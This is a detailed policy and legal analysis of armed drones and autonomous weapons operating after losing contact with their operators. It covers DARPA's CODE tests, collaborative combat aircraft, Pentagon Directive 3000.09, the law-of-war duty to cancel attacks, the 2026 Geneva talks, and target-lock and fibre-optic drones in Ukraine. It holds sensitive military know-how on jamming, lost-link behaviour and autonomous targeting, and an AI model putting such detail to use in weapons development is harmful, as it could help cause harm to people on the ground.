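The published results come from DARPA and its partners, who had good reasons to present the programme favourably. The results are good evidence that a team of six small drones can share tasks and continue a mission after losing contact with its commander, because the testers could see this directly. They give little information about how often the team made bad decisions.

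### Who approved the simulated attacks

In DARPA's account of the 2018 tests, the aircraft made simulated attacks on targets that appeared during the mission, in scenarios where communications were denied. DARPA does not say whether anyone approved the attacks.

The most natural reading is that nobody approved the attacks, and that the software applied rules of engagement loaded before the flight. DARPA wrote that the aircraft pursued their objectives "without live human direction". But it also described communications as "degraded or denied" and the team as working with "minimal communication", so a limited link may have survived at times, and a commander could have approved an attack through it. The aircraft may also have waited until they left the simulated jamming to ask for approval.

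DARPA's earlier material differs on whether a person approves each strike. In the May 2016 video, a person does. Scharre describes another video in which two teams of aircraft fly towards a surface-to-air missile that a person selected before launch. When a more urgent target appears on the way, one team diverts to attack it while the commander supervises, and nobody gives separate approval. In its technical instructions, DARPA asked developers to send the commander enough information to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase comes from the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which a later section covers.

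When Scharre asked Tousley about this, Tousley said that a human makes the final decision, "period". He seems to have meant the decision to send the team on its mission. When Scharre asked if a person would have to authorise every target, Tousley called it "a rule of engagement-dependent decision" and said that the rules might be looser in an intense war. He still wanted a low-capacity link to keep a person involved. He also acknowledged that a swarm could carry out its mission against the wrong target. He worried most about whether anyone could test such systems well enough to trust them.

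*Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 slide deck by D'Amico and Young, lists "Strike (with human confirmation)" among more than 35 demonstrations that APL had carried out over 15 years. The list covers the laboratory's own work on autonomy, so it does not establish what happened in the CODE flights.

A log of each simulated attack would settle the question if it included the state of the link and the time of any approval. The testers probably have one, since their system recorded the runs, but DARPA has not published it. The Yuma tests therefore support letting a similar team choose its routes, conduct searches and share tasks, but they are not evidence that software can safely choose targets by itself.

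### The software after DARPA

When the CODE programme ended in 2019, DARPA handed it to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys and maintains the Navy's aircraft. NAVAIR had already built a library of the algorithms and a laboratory for testing them. It offered the other services the software and a secure development environment so that the Army, for example, would not have to start from scratch.

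General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, put CODE on a much faster aircraft in October 2020. According to GA-ASI (2020), its aircraft division, the software controlled a jet-powered Avenger drone for more than two hours without a pilot steering it. An operator with a small computer set the objectives, and the software coordinated an air-to-air search by the Avenger and five virtual aircraft. The flight partly resolved the doubt about speed, but the company did not report any loss of contact.

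Seapower reported that on a later Avenger flight, the CODE software passed information between an infrared sensor and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The aircraft was thus using both CODE's fixed behaviours and a learned agent. GA-ASI (2025) reported that in February 2025 it also flew an Avenger with government-supplied autonomy software and a government-supplied interface for the supervising pilot.

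### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. Two prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes a government-owned standard that lets different companies' software run on different aircraft. The pilot gives basic directions and the software works out the rest, according to *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). The Navy is pursuing the same idea and in December 2025 held a second demonstration of several uncrewed aircraft coordinating with each other, according to *Navy Demonstrates AI-enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (Seapower,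 2026).

At a conference in 2026, Air Force Lt. Col. Matthew Borger said that the software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators check that the target is hostile and authorise the release of weapons. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026) reports that he attributed this to Pentagon policy. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy, reads it as allowing autonomous weapons after a review. Maj. Trent McMullen said at the same conference that his test teams require the software to ask permission before every simulated shot. Both officers were describing approval while the link works, and neither is reported as saying what the software does if nobody answers.

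The most detailed public account of the problem is *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), written in a personal capacity by Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A. Search writes that pilots know in advance what an older aircraft will do after losing contact, but software agents may not follow a script and can behave in ways that are unexpected but correct. He expects that an agent might one day control an entire flight, from engine start to the return to base, except for choosing targets and using weapons.

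Search's own flights show why this is hard to supervise. When the programme's autonomy software first flew on one of these aircraft, it had to hold a height and speed within an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search stepped in and commanded a heading planned beforehand. An expert on the software was also on call. Neither could have helped if the aircraft had lost its link.

Search reports that Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of manuals for these aircraft, but that no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether an agent's surprising behavior is clever or mistaken. He proposes a manual that rates tasks by how difficult they are for the software, which may differ from how difficult they are for people, and expresses the risk as a probability. The rating would also account for the operator's attention. A fighter pilot in the middle of an interception might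 be able to give an instruction only once every five minutes, leaving the uncrewed aircraft on its own for most of that time even though its link works.

Planners could limit surprises during an outage by letting the agent choose its actions within a set area for a set time, then having it switch to a fixed lost-link profile. Search's patrol example shows that even the first stage needs care. If one corner of the patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot flies round it, but an agent may change its whole pattern and cut the corner to cover more ground. If the corner closes after the link fails, the agent won't learn of it, so planners would have to make the original area small enough to stay safe if part of it closes.

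## Checking whether a vehicle may use force out of contact

Before a commander sends an armed vehicle where its link may fail, somebody has to check what it could attack while out of contact. American reviewers apply the law of war and a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. They need to find out who selected the target, what the vehicle may do if the situation changes, and who can still stop it.

In a hypothetical mission, an operator looks at a missile launcher parked on a farm at 14:00 and approves an attack on it. The commander allows the attack until 14:30 and within 2 km of the farm. The drone loses its link at 14:10 and reaches the farm at 14:20.

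### Who selected the target

The Pentagon classifies a weapon by who chooses its targets. The current public version of its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could override it.

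The link is not part of either definition. The drone in the example is semi-autonomous because a person chose that launcher, so it stays semi-autonomous when it flies the last ten minutes out of contact. Later sections cover drones that finish an attack by target lock and weapons that never had a link.

The same reasoning covers a fire-and-forget missile, which homes in on its target after launch without help from the crew. The directive lists such missiles as semi-autonomous provided that the crew's tactics maximise the probability that, when the seeker switches on, it can find only the targets the operator selected.

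That condition gets harder to meet as the flight gets longer. Suppose a crew fires at a warship that can sail at 30 knots, and the seeker searches everywhere the ship could have reached since launch. That area is a circle of about 11 square kilometres after a two-minute flight and about 270 after ten minutes. If other ships of similar size are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square kilometres, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is 1 percent after two minutes and 24 percent after ten. The crew's claim to have selected what the missile hits is therefore much weaker for the longer flight, even though the missile is the same. The directive gives no figure at which the claim fails, so a reviewer has to ask how old the operator's information will be when the weapon starts searching.

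An operator can also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose among its members. A model of tank is not a "specific target group" under the directive. An operator who picks a formation knows where it is and can consider what is around it, but naming a model leaves the operator with no judgment of the individual tanks the weapon may find, one of which could be next to a clinic. The model may not show whose tank it is either, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72.

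In the 2016 video of DARPA's CODE programme, the team of aircraft was ordered to destroy every anti-aircraft gun in a boxed area. The order named only a type of target, and the commander selected a specific gun by approving a particular strike. If the software had gone ahead without that approval because the link was down, it would have been acting as an autonomous weapon.

| What the operator decides | What the weapon does if the link fails | Likely class under the 2023 text |
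|---|---|---|
| Attack this launcher | Attacks that launcher | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack this column of tanks | Chooses a tank in the column | Semi-autonomous |
| Approve each target as the software finds it | Holds fire on new targets | Semi-autonomous |
| Approve each target as the software finds it | Starts choosing its own | Autonomous |
| Attack any tank of this model in the area | Chooses its own | Autonomous |

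The third and fourth rows may describe two copies of the same drone with one setting changed. An operator would see no difference between them until the link failed.

### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

The original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* directive (Department of Defense, 2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, when communications were "degraded or lost", the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

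The official 2023 text does not contain that sentence, and its flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review has no question about communications. Scharre (2023) called the new version the first major policy update since 2012.

Part of the old rule remains in the conditions for exemption from senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone that asks permission while its link works but picks its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs approval from senior officials even if it rarely uses that mode.

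Removing the sentence therefore changed less in practice than it seems. The 2012 text let the same senior officials approve a weapon that fell outside its standard categories, so it was not an absolute ban. Under both versions, anyone who wanted a drone to start choosing targets when its link failed needed those officials' approval.

The change matters more for weapons that choose a new target by mistake. Suppose the launcher in the example drives into a shed, and the drone's software switches to a similar-looking lorry nearby. The drone avoids senior review because nobody intended it to select targets autonomously. The 2012 sentence covered what the weapon did after losing communications, whatever its designers intended, so testers had something definite to check. Under the 2023 text, they have to rely on a general duty to minimise failures that lead to unintended attacks. A careful reviewer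 can still run the old test by cutting the link, hiding the selected target and watching what the weapon does.

Both versions list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but the 2023 definition adds that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A designer can cite this against a reviewer who wants the drone to hold fire whenever it is jammed.

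### What happens when the limits run out

Both versions require a weapon to complete an attack in a time that matches what its commander and operator intended. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and other relevant constraints. If the weapon cannot meet the requirements, both versions require it to end the engagement or turn to an operator before continuing. The 2023 version is stricter because the weapon must "obtain" further input from the operator, where the 2012 version required it only to "seek" that input.

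The difference matters when nobody can answer. A weapon can "seek" input by transmitting a question into a jammed channel, and a generous reader of the 2012 text might have let it carry on afterwards. To "obtain" input, it needs a reply, so without a link it can only end the engagement.

In the example, the drone reaches the farm at 14:20 and may attack if the launcher is still there. If a headwind delays it until 14:35, it must break off. It must also break off if the launcher has moved 3 km down the road, even if the drone can easily follow it. The operator might well have approved five more minutes or one more kilometre, but the drone cannot request either without a link.

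Inside the limits, however, the drone needs no further input before 14:30, so it may attack without a link. An autonomous weapon with the same limits could keep finding and attacking its own targets until then. In effect, a vehicle out of contact may attack only within the limits the commander approved, so most of the protection comes from how tightly those limits were set before take-off.

Suppose a bus parks beside the launcher at 14:15. The drone is within its time and area limits, so neither stops it. A limit on civilian vehicles near the target would stop it if the drone can detect them. The directive leaves commanders and designers to decide which constraints are relevant. A reviewer should ask for the full list and for test results on each constraint.

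The directive doesn't cover what the drone does after breaking off, so its lost-link profile has to take over. If nobody checked the attack limits against that profile, the drone could break off at 14:30 and fly home over a town with a live warhead.

### Who can still stop it

The 2023 text requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. It also includes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. An operator who has lost the uplink can't do any of this, so the weapon has to be stopped by something already on board, such as a time limit, or by another vehicle close enough to pass on an order.

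Since 2023, a Pentagon directive has let an autonomous weapon that protects a deployed drone or uncrewed boat skip senior review if it attacks only materiel (equipment, not people) and an operator supervises it. The directive defines supervision as the ability to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. It lists communications loss as a cause of failure, so a boat whose guns keep choosing targets after its link drops does not seem to meet that definition. The directive therefore seems to require either that the guns stop choosing targets when supervision ends or that the boat go through senior review. It doesn't say so explicitly, though, and a navy that expects attackers to jam a boat before they approach it has a strong reason to prefer a looser reading.

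The other exemptions cover supervised defence of bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack. A crewed ship is an easier case because its operators can sit beside the weapon and switch it off without a radio link.

### Senior review and the urgent-need waiver

An autonomous weapon outside these exemptions needs approval before formal development and again before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to its time and area limits, that its tests included possible enemy action, and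 that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

Testing and experiments do not count as fielding, so they do not need that second approval. A research project can therefore fly a team of aircraft that chooses simulated targets while out of contact, as CODE's aircraft may have done at Yuma.

Modifying an existing weapon can make it subject to review. If a unit installs an update that lets a previously semi-autonomous drone choose targets when jammed, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon that nobody has reviewed. The directive makes regional and other combatant commanders responsible for preventing this. It also calls for a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. A reviewer should ask for that record first, since it shows which uses officials assumed when they exempted the weapon.

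*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described the review under the Defense Department's 2012 directive as incredibly rigorous, and noted that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the longer 2023 version still did not forbid them.

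Outsiders cannot judge how rigorous the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems when asked whether any weapon had gone through the review. The group also wanted to know who decides when a review is necessary.

The requirement for senior review can be lifted in an emergency. Under the 2023 text, the deputy secretary of defense may waive it "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver works differently from its 2012 predecessor in two ways:

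- **Who may ask.** In 2012 the text named two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs together. Now any one of four officials may make the request.
- **Legal review.** In 2012 the waiver could not lift it. The 2023 paragraph has no such exception, but another paragraph separately requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver does not reach that one.

The waiver also leaves in place the rules on human judgment, testing, and ending an attack that exceeds its limits. A drone fielded under it must still stop at 14:30, but it skips the check by senior officials from outside the programme, who might have noticed that 14:30 was too late. The paragraph sets no expiry date for a waiver, so a reviewer who inherits a weapon fielded under one would want to know what the emergency was and whether it is over.

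### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The 2023 directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which reportedly gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite it. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described the president's instructions as a push to speed up the adoption of AI across the armed forces and national security agencies.

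The Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement by late November. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and kept it internal. Congress should learn of any change, because the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Until a new version is published, outsiders cannot know whether it restores the 2012 sentence on lost communications, leaves it out again, or goes further and lets some jammed weapons choose targets without senior review.

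Advisers disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating its definitions rather than replacing them, although people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The case for an update is fairly strong for lost links, because the distinction between targets a person has selected and targets a weapon selects still applies when the link is down. A definition based on supervision would change a weapon's class whenever jamming cut the link.

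The existing definitions are hard to test, though, because they depend on what a weapon is "intended" to do. A modest update could keep the two classes and add a rule that a semi-autonomous weapon without a link must not attack anything an operator has not selected. The Pentagon deleted a similar requirement in 2023. Under this rule, an enemy could protect any target not yet selected by cutting the link. Weapons meant to keep attacking new targets through heavy jamming should therefore go through senior review, which already allows for them.

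When a new directive appears, a reviewer should also check whether approvals and exemptions granted under the 2023 text remain valid. A drone exempted under the old definition of "semi-autonomous" may belong in a different class under the new one.

### The duty to call off an attack

Directive 3000.09 is one country's policy, and it also requires commanders to follow the law of war. A weapon can satisfy the directive and still be used in an unlawful attack.

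Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the precautions required in an attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

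The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats calling off an attack in response to new information as one of those precautions.

The duty was written for cases like the bus beside the launcher. An operator who could still receive the drone's camera images and send it commands would see the bus, judge whether the attack was still proportionate, and stop it if not. When the drone is out of contact, its camera may pick up the bus, but no person can make that judgment.

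### Does the duty apply when nobody can intervene?

Article 57 does not specify who must cancel the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend it. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, the rules that bind states regardless of treaties, describes a duty to do everything feasible. On this reading, an operator who has lost the link does not break the rule by failing to stop the drone.

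Existing weapons support that reading. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and armies have for decades fired missiles that accept no orders after launch. If the duty required that an attacker always be able to stop an attack, these weapons would be unlawful, but states have not treated them that way.

The main difficulty is the time between the crew's last look and impact. Suppose buses stop at the farm at random, once an hour on average. If a missile takes two minutes to arrive, there is about a 3 percent chance that a bus will turn up after the crew last looked. For a drone that arrives after 40 minutes without contact, the chance is 49 percent. To keep it below 5 percent, the crew's last look has to come no more than about three minutes before impact. The shell is therefore a good precedent for a drone that loses its link just before it strikes, but a poor one for a drone that has been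 out of contact for half an hour.

Another risk is that, if the duty disappears when nobody can intervene, a commander could escape it by sending vehicles out with no link at all. Those on the narrow side answer that the earlier duties still apply. A commander who expects jamming must account for it before launch when choosing the weapon, time window and area, and may have to call off the attack then. This answer seems right, but compliance would then depend entirely on a prediction. In the example, the commander would have to judge at 14:00 whether a bus might come before 14:30.

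The meaning of "becomes apparent" is less settled. It may mean apparent to a person, in which case nothing can become apparent on a drone that nobody is watching, even if its camera clearly shows the bus. But if a side equips a drone with software that can recognise a bus, the software's result should arguably count too. A reviewer does not need to settle this. If a drone can detect a change that would make its attack unlawful, its designers can program it to break off, which satisfies either reading. An enemy who learns the conditions can imitate them, for example by parking an empty bus beside every launcher, and this will prevent some attacks. Missing those attacks is less serious than hitting a full bus, which cannot be undone, because the drone can usually return another day.

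### Where governments and campaigners stand

The main parties to the dispute differ over how much control people must keep after launch:

The US position is that the law of war binds people, not weapons. The *Law of War Manual* states this for distinction and proportionality, the rules that protect civilians. The people who use a weapon must therefore employ it lawfully, but the weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements itself. American diplomats have resisted a fixed standard of human control and prefer the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. They have also argued that automatic features can protect civilians, citing munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. On this view, a timer that makes a drone break off at a set time may be an adequate substitute for an operator who could have stopped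 it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, wants tighter limits. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that choose their own targets after activation, so the definition probably excludes the launcher attack in the example. It would cover a drone that searched for launchers to attack, but such a drone could hardly keep operating in a jammed area if someone had to be able to switch it off.

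Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty that would keep attacks under meaningful human control. It doubts that software can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. On this view, a weapon that chooses its own targets would lose the human control that made its use acceptable when it lost its link, whatever limits the commander had set.

The disagreement mostly concerns weapons that select their own targets. When a person has selected the target, all three positions allow an attack to finish without a link in at least some cases, and their supporters would probably agree that a short delay is better than a long one. They disagree about whether limits set in advance can replace a person who can intervene. Tests can provide some relevant evidence, such as how often a drone detects a bus, but they can't show how much of a legal judgement a commander may make half an hour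 in advance.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have argued about this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members agreed on non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions about using weapons. The talks then turned to whether a new agreement should be binding.

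A review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026 was the best chance in five years to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. An expert group had produced a report with "elements for an instrument". In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots in asking governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on that report. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year.

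Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the convention's 128 member countries reached a deal at 4:30 on the Saturday morning after a week of talks. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war, with an expert group reporting back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding text. Because the convention works by consensus, Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and delegates met informally to get round its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

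Two EU diplomats said the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested mixing binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted stronger rules but softened their positions in the last hours for fear of ending with nothing.

It is still undecided whether the rules will be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement for that reason. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed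 a call for negotiations. The assembly works by majority vote, so a few states cannot block a text there, but they can refuse to join any resulting treaty.

The conference changed nothing for anyone reviewing a drone before 2028. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that lose their link, so the existing duties apply. The disagreement over cancelling an attack remains unresolved, and states that work together may take different positions on it. If an American drone flies from a British base or attacks in support of Austrian troops, the reviewer should ask before takeoff which country's interpretation applies.

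## Completing an attack on a target a person has chosen

Armed drones in Ukraine lose contact with their pilots every day. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, usually into the target. A Reaper that loses its link can fly home on a stored route, but a basic FPV drone has no stored route and often no satellite navigation, so it falls or drifts away.

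Some Russian and Ukrainian crews keep the pilot connected through a link that is hard to jam. Others use target lock, software that follows a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone to it even if the link fails.

### How FPV drones lose their pilots

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives one of the few public counts of how FPV flights end. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. Enemy jamming ended 31 percent of the team's flights, Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning ended about 3 percent, and interference from other drones ended at least another 3 percent. In the busiest areas, as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and a crew sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Some of the losses to enemy jamming were avoidable, because commanders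 occasionally insisted on a flight when the crew were almost certain that jammers were working near the target.

Many drones lose their link in the last seconds of an attack because the jammer is on or beside the target. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI* quotes a report by RUSI, a London defence research institute, which found short-range jammers on Russian vehicles and fighting positions. The drone gets closer to the jammer as it gets further from its pilot. If the pilot is 5 km away, the jammer is 250 metres away, and both transmit with the same power, the jammer's signal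 is 400 times stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone.

Russian forces also run larger jammers that cover wide areas and can cut a drone off before its pilot has seen any target. Target lock doesn't help then, because the software has nothing to follow.

A drone flying low can lose its link without any jamming. Jajcay's pilots sat up to 10 km from the target, and buildings and hills blocked the signal as the drone came down. Even over flat ground, by the radio-horizon formula given earlier, a drone 10 km from a ground-level antenna is out of reach below about 6 metres. Raising the antenna helps, but not when the target is behind a tall building. Pilots sometimes climb, aim the drone at the target and let it coast in after the link drops, but this is a poor way to hit a target as small as a doorway.

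Diving can also break a satellite link. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, connects to its pilot through an onboard Starlink terminal. Steep dives, which often end an attack, and sharp manoeuvres sometimes make the antenna lose the satellite, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. Business Insider interviewed him in August 2026, and UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, summarised his account.

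### Keeping the pilot connected

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable behind it. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio jamming can't block them, and the pilot normally keeps a clear picture until impact. The crew also doesn't need to wait for a free frequency. The drone can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle because it has no radio transmitter draining its battery.

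The cable can snag on an obstacle, and a drone that circles or doubles back may tangle it. If the cable breaks, the link is lost for good, whereas a radio link may come back after an outage. Several pilots told Jajcay they resisted using these drones. In April 2026, Verzun reported in *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line* that crews often had to carry three to five ground stations because the systems were incompatible. Ukraine also depends on imports for key materials, while observers widely think Russia has the advantage in domestic production.

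In mid-2025 a fibre drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio drone of similar range. If the cable never fails, the fibre drone has the lower cost per hit when link failures bring down more than half of the radio drones. On Jajcay's team they brought down about 37 percent, so radio was still cheaper on average. But the average doesn't show the days when jamming keeps radio drones from flying at all, and those may be the days that matter most. According to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026), the price of cable was since rising and fluctuating by a factor of two to six, and the ministry began adjusting its contracts so that manufacturers would not be stuck with fixed prices.

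The ministry's purchasing agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and the military had received about another 344,000 by April 2026. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, puts Ukraine's FPV drones at 4.5 million a year by 2025. If the two figures count comparable things, fibre made up roughly 8 percent of the 2025 total. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard carries out about one in ten Ukrainian strikes at the front, so its share may not be typical.

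Fibre-optic cables for drones are getting longer. A Chinese company is selling reels of up to 100 km in Russia (Safronov, 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*). A longer reel weighs more and leaves less capacity for explosives and battery, so an FPV drone probably cannot make full use of one. Countermeasures to fibre were already in development, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal.

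Frequency hopping keeps the radio link but makes it harder to jam. The pilot's transmitter and the drone switch channels together many times, so a jammer has to cover all the channels or keep up with the changes. Jajcay found that this was still rare on FPV drones in 2025 because it needs better radios than the cheap ones in common use. The American company Skydio used fixed frequencies on its older X2 reconnaissance drone, which struggled against Russian jamming and gave the company a bad name among Ukrainian troops.

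The V-BAT, a larger American reconnaissance aircraft, did better. Its maker, Shield AI, delivered a few to Ukraine in the summer of 2024 that relied on frequency hopping and stronger radio links. Later that year the company tested the aircraft against seven powerful jammers at once on a Ukrainian range. CSIS, whose account draws on its discussions with the company, reports that it passed but does not define a pass. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 km behind the front and flew it a further 95 km into contested territory, where it found a battery of Russian air defence missiles for Ukrainian rocket artillery to hit. The aircraft also carried software that estimates its position without GPS, so the account does not show how much of the result came from the radio. The result is weak evidence about FPV drones, which are much cheaper and fly much lower.

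A relay is a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the attacking drone and passes signals between them. It can stay high enough to keep hills and buildings from blocking the signal when the attacking drone descends. But it requires another aircraft, and jamming or gunfire may disable it when it is needed. In a mesh network, every drone acts as a relay for the others. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia uses these networks in its long-range attack drones, which now carry cameras, to strike precise targets in Kyiv.

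Satellite terminals remove the need for a nearby antenna. In *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) reports watching crews of the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment launch the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone whose pilot can sit in a control room anywhere in Ukraine. But the drone then depends on the satellite network, as the US Navy's test boats did when the Starlink outage left them drifting, and the link may still drop in the final dive. There do not seem to be public figures for how many drones use relays, frequency hopping or satellite terminals.

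### What the pilot decides under target lock

Target lock accepts that the link may fail. Designs differ, but the work usually goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches through its camera.
2. The pilot identifies a target and marks it on the screen.
3. The software follows the marked object and steers the drone towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues to the object without the pilot.

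Zhluktenko called this very useful because Ukrainian pilots often lose the signal before they hit anything. He said that many Ukrainian drones now have it, and that every system on the battlefield still keeps a person in the control loop to a considerable degree. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module called TFL-1 that also pursues a target after the pilot has chosen it. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* quotes a soldier of Ukraine's 58th brigade, who said of a tank his crew hit this way, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

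Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* includes video that Russian forces recorded from the feed of a Ukrainian drone that continued to its target after losing its signal. The drone must still have been transmitting video for the Russians to record it, so it may have lost only the pilot's commands. In that case, the pilot might have watched the whole attack without being able to change it.

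Designs vary in how much control the pilot keeps while the link still works. Drone makers told CSIS that VGI-9 was among the most widely used systems. It lets the pilot make small corrections after locking on. Ukraine's defence ministry says the pilot of F-Drones' LITAVR drone controls only the speed in the final phase and the rest is automatic. Neither description mentions a way to cancel the attack. CSIS says more generally that Ukrainian operators can override automatic functions, but a reviewer would want to see this demonstrated on the particular drone.

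Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, makes the Blaze, a drone that intercepts other drones. A person confirms each attack, and the drone then guides itself to the target. If the link breaks, it destroys itself instead of completing the attack. Interceptors often fly over the people they defend, so the company has good reason for this rule. The same rule on a drone that attacks tanks would let any tank with a jammer protect itself.

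According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine does not officially field systems that select and engage targets without a person, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That seems to conflict with the defence ministry's June 2026 description of an interceptor that automated 95 percent of the attack. An operator chose the target and gave the order, and the system tracked and hit it. The prohibition may apply to choosing the target rather than chasing it. Ukrainian law doesn't clarify this, since it had no definition of an autonomous weapon in early 2025.

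Target lock spread from a very small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but it is unclear whether it got them. In mid-2025 Business Insider reported the Institute for the Study of War's finding that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, as quoted in the institute's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

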